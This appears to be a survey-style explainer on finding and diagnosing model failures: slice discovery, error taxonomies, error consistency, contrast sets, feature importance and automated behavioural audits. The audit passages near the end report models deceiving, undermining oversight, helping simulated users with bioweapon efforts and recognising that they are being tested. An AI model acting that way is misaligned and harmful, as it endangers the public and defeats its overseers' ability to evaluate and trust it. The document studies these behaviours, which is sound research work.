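Researchers can plant faults in a model to test whether a method finds them, but an analyst also has to look at a slice and work out what is wrong with the model. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning could do this. The model detected objects in everyday photographs and had no planted faults.

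Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, with the model's misses outlined in red. Some sets came from Domino and some from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method. The rest were random samples of the model's misses, like those an analyst would look through by hand. The students did not know how each set had been chosen. For each set, they described one group of photographs they thought the model did badly on, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the photographs that fitted the description.

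This produced 180 guesses. The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each guess. For 44 guesses they could not find 15 matching photographs, which left 136 to test. They measured the model's accuracy on the matching photographs and counted a guess as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general.

| Source of the 20 photographs | Photographs that fitted the guess, on average | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
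|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 8.8 | 35% | 65% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 51% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 27% |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random misses was too small to rule out chance. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the guesses were wrong. A developer who acted on a wrong guess might spend months collecting photographs the model didn't need.

The students could not reliably tell which of their guesses were wrong. Guesses based on one of the two methods were correct 61% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the guess. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods themselves cause this. The methods look for examples with a high error rate, so they can pick out the failures from a group on which the model does no worse than usual. Suppose a model misses 30 out of 100 trains in snow, and also misses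 30% of all other trains. A slice made up of 20 of those 30 misses would contain only snowy photographs and only failures, so people would wrongly blame the snow. Counting only blurred mistakes leads to the same error. In both cases, the remedy is to check the model on a fair sample of the whole group.

People also disagreed about how to describe the same slice. Three students looked at each slice, and all three described the same group for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of these slices, all three descriptions were different. One person's description of a slice is best treated as one of several possible explanations.

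### Appearance or cause

Later methods differ mainly in how they define a coherent group. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of coherence that doesn't need slices to be labelled in advance. The method links each example to its k nearest neighbours in embedding space. A slice's compactness is the number of links between its members divided by the number of members, so a group of photographs that are close neighbours scores higher than a scattered collection.

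Their algorithm gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards high loss, the second rewards compactness, and λ sets the balance. A cap on the total weight keeps the slice small. Because the algorithm uses only the loss, it also works for tasks other than classification, such as finding objects in road scenes. On a benchmark built from Domino's test cases, 61% of the ten examples it ranked highest belonged to the planted slice when the fault was a rare type of example. Domino's figure was 53%. For shortcuts, the figures were 47% and 36%.

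This finds planted slices better, but it doesn't solve the problem with the snowy trains. The formula still favors examples with high loss, so it can still leave out the examples in a group that the model got right. A more compact slice may also be more convincing, but Johnson's students were no more likely to be right about the slices that looked most consistent.

In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) consider a slice coherent if its mistakes are "wrong for the same reason", and they look for that reason in the training data. For each held-out example, they estimate how much removing each training example and retraining the model would change the loss. They then group examples that depend on the training data in similar ways. Unlike Domino, their method, InfEmbed, needs access to the model's internals. It found planted slices more precisely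 than Domino in eight of nine comparisons.

Its groups can combine mistakes that a person sorting photographs by appearance would be unlikely to put together. When the researchers ran it on an image classifier with 69% accuracy, one group consisted mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most increased the loss on this group all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake.

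In another test, the researchers added a mark to every training X-ray from one age group and left the held-out X-rays unmarked. The model made many mistakes on that age group. InfEmbed grouped these mistakes into a slice, and about 80% of the training examples it ranked as most harmful to the slice carried the mark. The researchers knew the cause because they had added the mark themselves, but in ordinary use an analyst has to look at the harmful training examples and decide which feature matters. InfEmbed also can't find a type of mistake that doesn't occur in the held-out data.

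### Categories written by a reader model

A language model's wrong answer is often several paragraphs long and shows where the working went wrong. Answers to similar questions can fail in quite different ways, so grouping questions by subject would miss much of this detail. In ErrorMap, a method from researchers at IBM, Stanford and MIT, a reader model goes through the answers instead (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, 2026).

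In the first stage, the reader model receives a question, a wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage. It then names the first major error, since later errors often follow from it, and writes a short label and summary. If it finds no error, it leaves the label and summary blank, which should remove some correct answers that had been marked wrong.

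One problem was to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The only solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order. A small Gemini model found all three orders in its working but put only one in its final answer. The reader model labelled this "Incomplete solution set".

The second stage groups thousands of such labels into categories. The reader model receives a batch of up to 500 labels with their frequencies and proposes categories with short descriptions. It revises the categories as it receives more batches, then checks the whole list for overlaps and assigns every label to one category. Repeating the procedure within a category can divide it further.

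The researchers applied ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, programming and the use of software tools. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, for a total of 7,049. This produced ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of 17 error categories that others can use to compare models. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer computation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most of the models named in the study are now several generations old, so the categories are likely to stay useful longer than the reported percentages.

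"Missing Required Element" has the highest published percentage, at 15.6%. It covers answers that leave out something the question asked for, like the equation above. Misunderstanding the task is next at 11.5%, followed by errors of logical reasoning at 9.1%. But the order depends on how failures are weighted. Three of the datasets alone contain 947 logical errors, which would be 13% of all 7,049 failures, so the percentages probably average over datasets instead of counting every failure equally. Logical reasoning comes first in the main list of categories, which is ordered by frequency.

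Developers use those three datasets, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, as demanding tests of reasoning and knowledge. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of the errors on them were only weakly related to reasoning and seemed more technical. If so, a low score on such a test is a poor guide to how well a model reasons.

However, half of the 44% comes from computation errors, a category that includes "faulty derivations" as well as arithmetic slips. In one example, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. It used a formula that applies only to planes in general position, which these were not, and answered 166 instead of 48. Most people would call choosing the wrong formula a reasoning mistake, and if all computation errors were counted as reasoning mistakes, the 44% would fall to about 22%. The true figure is probably between the two.

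### How far to trust the categories

In the main check on ErrorAtlas, a second reader model received an error with two labels, the one ErrorMap had assigned and another drawn at random from the list, and picked the better fit. It chose ErrorMap's label 92% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so a reader that recognised the right label in some cases and guessed in the rest would need to recognise it in 84% of cases to score 92%.

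The test is also easier than the sorting it is meant to check. The hard part of sorting errors is choosing between similar categories, such as "Missing Required Element" and "Incomplete Reasoning", and a random alternative is seldom similar to the assigned label. Suppose every error fitted two categories equally well and ErrorMap picked between them at random. The random alternative would be the other plausible category only once in 16 times. The second reader would choose the assigned label half the time in those cases and nearly always in the rest. The score would be about 15/16 + 1/32, or 97%. A score of 92% therefore shows that the labels are rarely absurd, but is little evidence that the percentages for similar categories are right.

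Rerunning the first stage is more informative. The researchers reworded the instructions to the reader model and compared 100 pairs of old and new labels by hand. In 45 pairs, the labels shared an idea but one covered only part of the other. In 30, they differed in how specific they were. In 25, they named different errors. Sorting the labels into broad categories would remove some of the differences, but a quarter of pairs naming different errors is a lot when the result depends on which error counts as the first major one.

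The list of categories was steadier. With a larger sample of 15% of failures and reworded instructions, the reader model produced 88% of the original categories. A smaller reader model with a 5% sample produced 52%, including eight of the ten most common. ErrorMap's results for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro were also close to those of the test's creators, who had sorted the model's mistakes by hand. The common categories therefore seem real. Small differences between two models' percentages deserve much less confidence, particularly because the method sorts only failures and can't show how often the same flaw appears in correct answers.

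### Searching for new mistakes

ErrorMap can sort only the mistakes that existing tests have already exposed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a system that writes new questions and concentrates on the areas where a model fails. It starts with questions from existing benchmarks. At each step it either moves to a topic it has not covered or writes a variation on an earlier question. To decide which earlier question to build on, it calculates a score for each candidate:

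failure rate + β · √(ln N / n).

The failure rate is the share of the candidate's variations that the model got wrong, n is the number of times the system has tried the candidate, and N is the number of tries for the question the candidate came from. The second term is large for candidates that the system has rarely tried, which keeps the system from testing only the first weakness it finds.

A language model writes the questions and uses web searches and short computer programs to establish the correct answers. Once the system has collected enough failures, it creates an embedding for each one from the question and a description of the error, so that failures can be grouped by what went wrong as well as by subject. For each cluster, a reader model receives a few typical failures and a few from the edge of the cluster. Each edge case comes with the most similar question that the tested model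 answered correctly, which gives the reader model evidence of where the weakness stops. The reader model then describes the weakness.

One cluster involved designing databases. The tested model correctly created a separate table for authors, then stored the author's name again in the table of books. Anyone correcting a name would have to change it in both tables, which the question had asked the model to prevent.

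The system divides failures more finely than existing benchmarks do. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it grouped 108 failures into ten clusters, while 121 benchmark failures formed only four. But depending on the model, 32% to 51% of the failures belonged to no cluster, so a list of the clusters may leave them out.

Huang and colleagues had five people check the results, and they judged about 94% of the reference answers to be correct. They also saw sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and identified the one from the other cluster 93% of the time. Guessing would have scored 20%, so this test is harder than the one for ErrorAtlas, and it was done by people rather than a model. The result shows that the failures within a cluster are recognizably similar. As with the photographs, a group of similar failures can still suggest a false rule, so a good next step would be to write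 new questions from each description and see whether the model fails them unusually often.

Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions the system wrote for it, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5. If 6% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for about a fifth of GPT-5.2's apparent failures. The number of clusters also fell, from 16 for GPT-3.5 to 5 for GPT-5.2. The researchers take this as a sign that newer models have fewer kinds of weakness, which is plausible, but there were also fewer failures to cluster.

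### When two models make the same mistakes

Two models with the same accuracy may have learned different rules. If they get the same examples wrong, they are more likely to rely on the same features. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed measuring this overlap in errors with Cohen's kappa, which researchers also use to measure agreement between annotators, and called the result error consistency.

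Two models agree on an example if both are right or both are wrong. Their expected agreement is how often they would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and are both wrong on 80.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 880 | 20 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 80 |

They agree on 960 of the 1,000 questions, or 96%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, and both would be wrong on only about ten. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.78, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.85.

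Kappa can reach 1 only if the two models are equally accurate. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, kappa can't exceed 0.29, even if the weaker model fails on every example the stronger one fails on. A low kappa between a strong model and a weak one is therefore not good evidence that they work differently.

Kappa can also be high for reasons other than a shared strategy. If both models always get 800 easy questions out of the 1,000 right, and each has an even chance on each of the other 200, they would both be wrong on about 50 questions. Kappa would then be 0.44, even though the models' guesses are independent. Faulty labels have a similar effect. If 44 of each model's 100 mistakes were really correct answers to mislabelled questions, close to the proportion of unsound mistakes on ImageNet, the models would share all 44. Kappa would be about 0.41 even if their genuine mistakes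 were independent.

Comparing models with people helps to rule out these explanations, since people should also struggle with pictures that are hard for everyone and disagree with faulty labels. Geirhos and colleagues found that image networks of that period made very similar mistakes, whatever their design. Error consistency between networks and people was little higher than chance, even for a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, which behaved much like an ordinary one. The networks therefore seemed to share a strategy that people did not use, though the result doesn't identify it.

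With multiple-choice questions, researchers can also check whether two models choose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the wrong ones would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used its own chance-corrected measure and also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Faulty reference answers could contribute to this trend, because two good models will often agree on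 the correct answer and both be marked wrong.

Models can also fail in distinctive ways. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) studies five small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks whose outputs a program could check, such as writing code in a specialised language called MLIR. The researchers collected invalid outputs from each model and had a larger language model write short programs, called filters, to recognise patterns in them. They dropped filters that also rejected the model's valid outputs. One filter caught Qwen2.5-7B using an operation that does not exist in MLIR. The researchers then tried each model's filters on the other models' invalid outputs.

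| Task | Invalid outputs caught in the same model | Invalid outputs caught in other models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing MLIR code | 69.4% | 24.4% |
| Designing drug-like molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% |
| Summarising without revealing private data | 83.4% | 68.1% |

The filters transferred well for summaries, probably because there are few ways to reveal a name. There are many more ways to write invalid code, and each model made its own kinds of errors there. This is compatible with the finding that models tend to fail on the same questions. Kappa records only whether both models failed, while a filter has to match how they failed, and two programs for the same difficult task can be invalid for different reasons. The five models were also small, and errors are most similar among large models.

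Shared mistakes are a problem for any method that relies on a reader model, because a reader that makes the same mistake as the model it is examining may accept the faulty step and attribute the error to something else. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found a related bias in language models that graded answers, which gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Agreement between two reader models on a label is stronger evidence if they have low error consistency on questions of the same kind, and a sample checked by people is stronger evidence still.

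## Testing an explanation with chosen inputs

Mistakes that have something in common suggest a rule that the model may be following. An analyst can test this by writing inputs for which the suspected rule and the correct rule give different answers, and seeing which answer the model gives. The test requires no access to the internals, and it works even if the held-out data contains no suitable examples.

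### Pairs that differ in one respect

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, ran such a test on models that decide whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models had learned three shortcuts, each of which works for most ordinary sentence pairs. Their test set, HANS, contains many pairs for which the shortcuts fail, similar to these invented ones:

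| Suspected shortcut: a sentence implies... | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The judge was thanked by the lawyer | The judge thanked the lawyer |
| any unbroken run of its words | The singer beside the guard laughed | The guard laughed |
| any complete phrase inside it | If the train left, the driver waited | The train left |

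The models did very poorly, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. This is good evidence that they used the shortcuts, because McCoy and colleagues had predicted which sentences would cause trouble. It is not conclusive, since a model that could not process the passive voice would also fail on the example of the judge and the lawyer.

Researchers can also make test pairs by editing examples from an existing test set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) did this for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts on each dataset made small edits, usually to change the correct answer. In one film review, they replaced a failure to make "any meaningful connection with the audience" with "a deep connection". An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets every version right. Most edits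 took one to three minutes, so a thousand took about a working week.

| Task | Score on the original test set | Score on edited examples | Sets with every version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a film review is positive | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Deciding whether a sentence is true of two pictures | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

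Each film review had one edited version with the opposite correct answer, so a model that gets only one of the two right has given both the same answer. This probably happened in most of the 22% of pairs that the model failed, because it got only about 6% of the original reviews wrong.

The last task in the table shows how a contrast set can reveal a rule. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the final phrase belongs to "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to "spaghetti". Such sentences offer only two reasonable choices, and the last noun determines which is correct. A program that passes only 17% of the sets must be basing its choice mainly on the words before that noun. The same program scored 95.7% on a standard test of grammatical analysis, where such sentences are too rare to affect the total much.

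To check whether the edited examples were harder, Gardner and colleagues took four of the tests themselves, with nobody answering examples they had written. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On Quoref, a reading test, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so harder questions may account for part of the model's fall from 70.5% to 55.4%.

### A routine for choosing the tests

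Chosen inputs can only test what somebody thought to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method based on software testing that aims to reduce this limitation. The analyst works through a list of abilities that most language tasks need, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and considers three types of test for each. The first uses simple sentences with known answers, the second makes a change that should not affect the answer, and the third makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. The last two types only compare a model's answers with each other, so they work on unlabelled text.

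The analyst can produce many cases at once by writing a template, such as "I didn't {verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each gap. A program then fills in every combination. Ribeiro and colleagues used such tests on three commercial programs that classify text as positive, negative or neutral.

| Test | Microsoft failed | Google failed | Amazon failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not count as negative | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
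| Replacing one place name with another should make no difference | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Adding a phrase like "You are lame" should not make a text more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

A failure rate describes one kind of sentence, not an ability in general. Microsoft's program failed every test in the first row, but only 18.8% of those with sentences like "The food is not poor". A thousand sentences from one template are also far from independent, so a narrow confidence interval around the rate would mean little.

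Held-out accuracy can hide these failures even when the held-out data include sentences of the kind being tested. A version of BERT trained on film reviews was right on 91.5% of the held-out sentences with a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests like the one about the awful plane. Real reviews probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion that the short test sentences lack.

The most informative tests change one detail and keep the rest of the sentence fixed. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man's and woman's names were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. All four versions have the same grammar, so trouble with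 negation can't explain the differences. The model must have relied partly on an association between jobs and the gender of names.

The list of abilities helped people find faults. Eighteen participants spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without CheckList wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 faults they considered worth investigating. Those with the list and the templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such faults. The team responsible for Microsoft's program also found many previously unknown faults in a session of about five hours, although customers had been reporting problems for years.

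Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. The commercial programs correctly treated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the programs were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. Gardner and colleagues make the same point about contrast sets, which cannot include every possible edit of an example.

Tests of this design are still useful for current models. *Humanity's First Exam* contains families of close variants on which the best models still make mistakes, and these resemble contrast sets with repeated tries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a language model released in May, describes another paired test. Each pair of questions concerns something that does not exist. One question asks whether it exists, and the other assumes it does, for example by asking how people usually apply it. A model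 passes if it rejects the false premise both times. If it rejects the premise only when asked directly, it can't have given the other answer out of ignorance. Opus 4.8 did better on this test than Anthropic's earlier models.

### Averages over many changed inputs

If a model's inputs are the columns of a table, an analyst can make the same kind of change in every row and average the results. Leo Breiman introduced one way to do this in *Random Forests* (2001), now called permutation importance. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each row gets another row's value, and measures how much the model's error grows. For feature j,

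importance = (1/K) Σₖ L(Xⱼₖ) − L(X),

where L is the average error, X is the original table, Xⱼₖ is the table after the k-th shuffle of column j, and K is the number of shuffles. The model stays the same throughout.

Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands, as 3 × size − 20 × distance, with size in square metres and distance to the nearest station in kilometres. The analyst can see only the model's predictions.

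| House | Size | Distance | Actual price | Prediction | Shuffled size | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 165 | 160 | 80 | 220 |
| 2 | 80 | 3 | 175 | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 245 | 240 | 60 | 120 |
| 4 | 120 | 1 | 335 | 340 | 100 | 280 |

The average error rises from 5 to 90. Over all 24 possible orders, it rises by an average of 70 for size and 17.5 for distance, so the model relies much more on size than on distance to predict these prices.

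Permutation importance gives the amount of reliance but not its direction. For that, analysts often use partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). The analyst sets a feature to the same value v in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values:

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v),

where f is the model and n is the number of rows. For size, the calculation looks like this:

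| House | Predicted price at 60 m² | At 80 m² | At 100 m² | At 120 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 220 | 280 | 340 |
| 2 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
| 3 | 120 | 180 | 240 | 300 |
| 4 | 160 | 220 | 280 | 340 |
| Average | 140 | 200 | 260 | 320 |

The average rises by 60 for every 20 square metres, or 3 per square metre, which matches the formula. An average can hide effects that cancel out. If a model added 40 to the price for a garage in the suburbs and subtracted 40 for one in the centre, the partial dependence for garages would be flat in a table with equal numbers of suburban and central homes. Plotting a separate line for each row would reveal the two effects.

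### Features that go together

Both methods can mislead when two features are correlated. Suppose four other houses have areas of 60, 80, 100 and 120 square metres and have 3, 4, 5 and 6 rooms, so each has one room per 20 square metres. Each house costs 3 per square metre. The four models below all predict these prices perfectly. The importances are averages over all possible shuffles.

| Model | Importance of size | Importance of rooms | Rise in partial dependence from 60 to 120 m² | Prediction for 120 m² with 3 rooms |
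|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × size | 75 | 0 | 180 | 360 |
| B: 60 × rooms | 0 | 75 | 0 | 180 |
| C: 1.5 × size + 30 × rooms | 37.5 | 37.5 | 90 | 270 |
| D: 3 × size if there are 20 m² per room, otherwise 250 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 250 |

The zeros for models A and B describe those models correctly, but someone could easily mistake them for facts about houses and conclude from model B that size has nothing to do with price. In model C, the importance is split between the two features, so each seems half as important as in a model that uses only one of them.

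The problem is worse for Model D, which prices every real house by size alone, at 3 per square metre. Size and rooms still come out as equally important, and the partial dependence rises by only a quarter of the true amount. Shuffling one column creates houses unlike any in the data, such as one with six rooms in 60 square metres, and most of the result depends on the model's predictions for them. Complicated models can behave unpredictably on such inputs because nothing in training determined their output there.

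A partial remedy is to shuffle correlated columns together, so that each house gets both its size and its number of rooms from one other house. The importance of the pair is then 75 for all four models. This avoids unrealistic houses, but it can't show which of the two features a model uses. For that, the analyst needs an input that breaks the usual correlation, such as a real loft of 120 square metres with three rooms. The last column shows that each of the four models would give it a different price.

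### Readable stand-ins

Instead of measuring one feature at a time, an analyst can try to describe the whole model with a simpler one. The analyst collects inputs, records the complex model's answers, and fits a short formula or a small set of if-then rules to those answers rather than to the true outcomes. The quality of this stand-in is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models agree:

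fidelity = (number of inputs with the same answer from both) / (number of inputs).

The analyst should measure fidelity on inputs that were not used to fit the stand-in, and compare it with the fidelity of a trivial rule. If a model classes 90% of patients as low-risk, a stand-in that classes every patient as low-risk has a fidelity of 90% but explains nothing. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a good stand-in should copy the complex model's mistakes.

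A medical case shows why people want readable models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model. But another method learned readable rules from the same records, and one of those rules predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

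Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment more than offset the added risk. Using this pattern to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the care that had kept them alive. Testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients among them had received the same intensive care. The researchers chose not to use the neural network, which could have learned this pattern and others like it that nobody had noticed.

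Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They fitted a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features:

log-odds of death = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σⱼₖ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here b is a constant, and the log-odds are a rescaled probability that can take any value. Each contribution can be complicated, but a doctor can view it as a graph. The model was about as accurate as the best uninterpretable ones, and it too gave asthma a negative contribution. An expert could see this and correct only the asthma graph. Deleting the asthma column and refitting would be less safe, because the effect could reappear in features correlated with asthma, such as certain symptoms.

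Both readable models learned from the patients' outcomes, not from the neural network's predictions, so neither was strictly a stand-in for the network. They showed that the misleading pattern was in the data and that a model could learn it. To find out whether the network had learned it too, the researchers could have tested the network on pairs of patient records that differed only in asthma.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that even an accurate stand-in is a poor basis for important decisions. A stand-in with 90% fidelity disagrees with the original model in one case in ten, and the person affected can't know whether their case is one of those. Even when the two models agree, they may reach the same answer from different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts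 use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, and the formula depended on race even after it took age and criminal history into account. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to use age in a more complicated way than the formula allowed. Because age and race are correlated in the data, part of the effect of age could have appeared in the formula as an effect of race. She recommends using a readable model from the start.

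The houses show that her logic is right. Model A has 100% fidelity as a stand-in for model B on all four real houses, although A uses size and B uses rooms. But her objection applies to a stand-in presented as a finished explanation. An analyst can instead treat the stand-in as a guess and measure its fidelity on inputs where it and rival guesses would disagree, such as the loft, where A's prediction would differ from B's.

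Her recommendation is persuasive when a readable model does equally well, as in the pneumonia case. But an outsider checking a company's model can't replace it, so for them a stand-in that has passed well-chosen tests is better than no description.

### Questions written by another model

Shuffled columns and short formulas don't help much with a language model whose inputs and answers are long conversations. People can write test conversations by hand, but this takes time, and a fixed script doesn't allow follow-up questions after a surprising answer. Developers therefore use a second model to generate questions during the conversation.

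Anthropic ran such an automated audit on Claude Opus 4.8 before its release. Two investigator models each worked through about 1,300 scenario descriptions, mostly written by people, which gave about 2,600 sessions. The scenarios covered attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, routine work and situations meant to produce surprises. One investigator was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and the other was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

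In each session, the investigator tries to find out how the tested model behaves in the scenario. It writes the instructions and the user's messages, and usually invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also write text as if the tested model had produced it and see whether the model continues in the same way. If an approach fails, the investigator can return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. Some sessions use real software on isolated computers, and some continue from records of real work inside Anthropic. A separate judge model then reads the session and scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen measures, such as deceiving users, excessive praise and ignoring explicit limits.

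Opus 4.8 scored better than Opus 4.7 on most of these measures. The audit also found that the model's answers to politically contested questions could shift towards the view most associated with the language of the request. An analyst can check this by asking the same question in two languages. Opus 4.8 also occasionally helped simulated users with extreme misuse, including efforts to develop biological weapons.

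An average score from such an audit doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because it depends on which scenarios people chose and how hard the investigator pushes. It is more useful for comparing models that have gone through the same audit. If a behaviour appeared in none of the 1,300 scenarios, the rule of three would put its rate below about 0.23%, but only for scenarios drawn from the same mix. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic connected such recognition to the model's choices in 43% of the audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

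Both investigators were Anthropic models, so they may share blind spots. Anthropic found that they generally agreed, and that choosing one over the other would never have reversed a significant difference between two tested models. The nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute provided a stronger, external check by running a similar audit with 346 scenarios. They used investigators from Anthropic and OpenAI, and three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored every session. Opus 4.8 had the best results of the publicly available models on nearly all of the six measures reported. Because the judges came from three companies, bias in one developer's judge is a less likely explanation for this result.

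### Exploring and measuring

The outside audit used Petri, an open-source tool that can test any language model. Anthropic first applied it to 14 leading models with 111 scenario instructions, and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs so that the results do not depend on a company whose own models are being tested. Version 3 has an add-on that runs tests with the same instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

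Petri is meant for exploration. It can rewind and change course, and it produces transcripts in which a researcher may notice something unexpected. Once the researcher has a particular behaviour in mind, another open tool, Bloom, can estimate how readily it appears. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any examples, and writes a detailed account of what to look for.
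2. It invents many scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It plays the user and the tools in each scenario, without rewinding.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. It has the same limitation as the audit scores because the scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour.

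To check the method, Gupta and colleagues took ten odd habits and, for each one, compared a model given secret instructions to show the habit with the same model without the instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the model promoted itself about as much without the instructions. This is a fairly easy test, since habits that come from written instructions may be easier to bring out than those that come from training.

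The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked the transcripts much as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both.

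The choice of questioner also affected the results. One planted habit was becoming more and more peppy. When GPT-5 played the user, the average scores of the models with and without this habit differed by only about one point out of ten. With other models as the user, the difference was about six points. A researcher who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the habit was barely there. Bloom's rates are therefore comparable only between runs with the same settings, and a low rate is more convincing if several different questioners failed to elicit the behaviour. Other tools, such as SURF, give up on realistic scenarios and search directly for inputs that trigger a behaviour where it doesn't belong.

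## Reading a sample of the training data

When a tester finds an odd behaviour, the training data is the obvious place to look for its source. The tester can also read the data first, because a coincidence in it suggests what to test in the model. Some data changes a model in ways no reader would foresee, but many faults are easy to see by reading.

A wrong label, such as a photograph of a dog recorded as a cat, is the easiest fault to see because it is visible in a single row. Finding a feature that happens to correlate with the label requires comparing many rows. In the pneumonia data, for example, counting the labels by hospital would have exposed the shortcut before training began.

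A missing group is harder still to notice, because the reader needs a list of what should be there. If none of 1,000 random rows is in Swahili, then by the rule of three the share of Swahili is below about 0.3%. A dataset of 940,000 rows could still contain about 2,800 Swahili rows.

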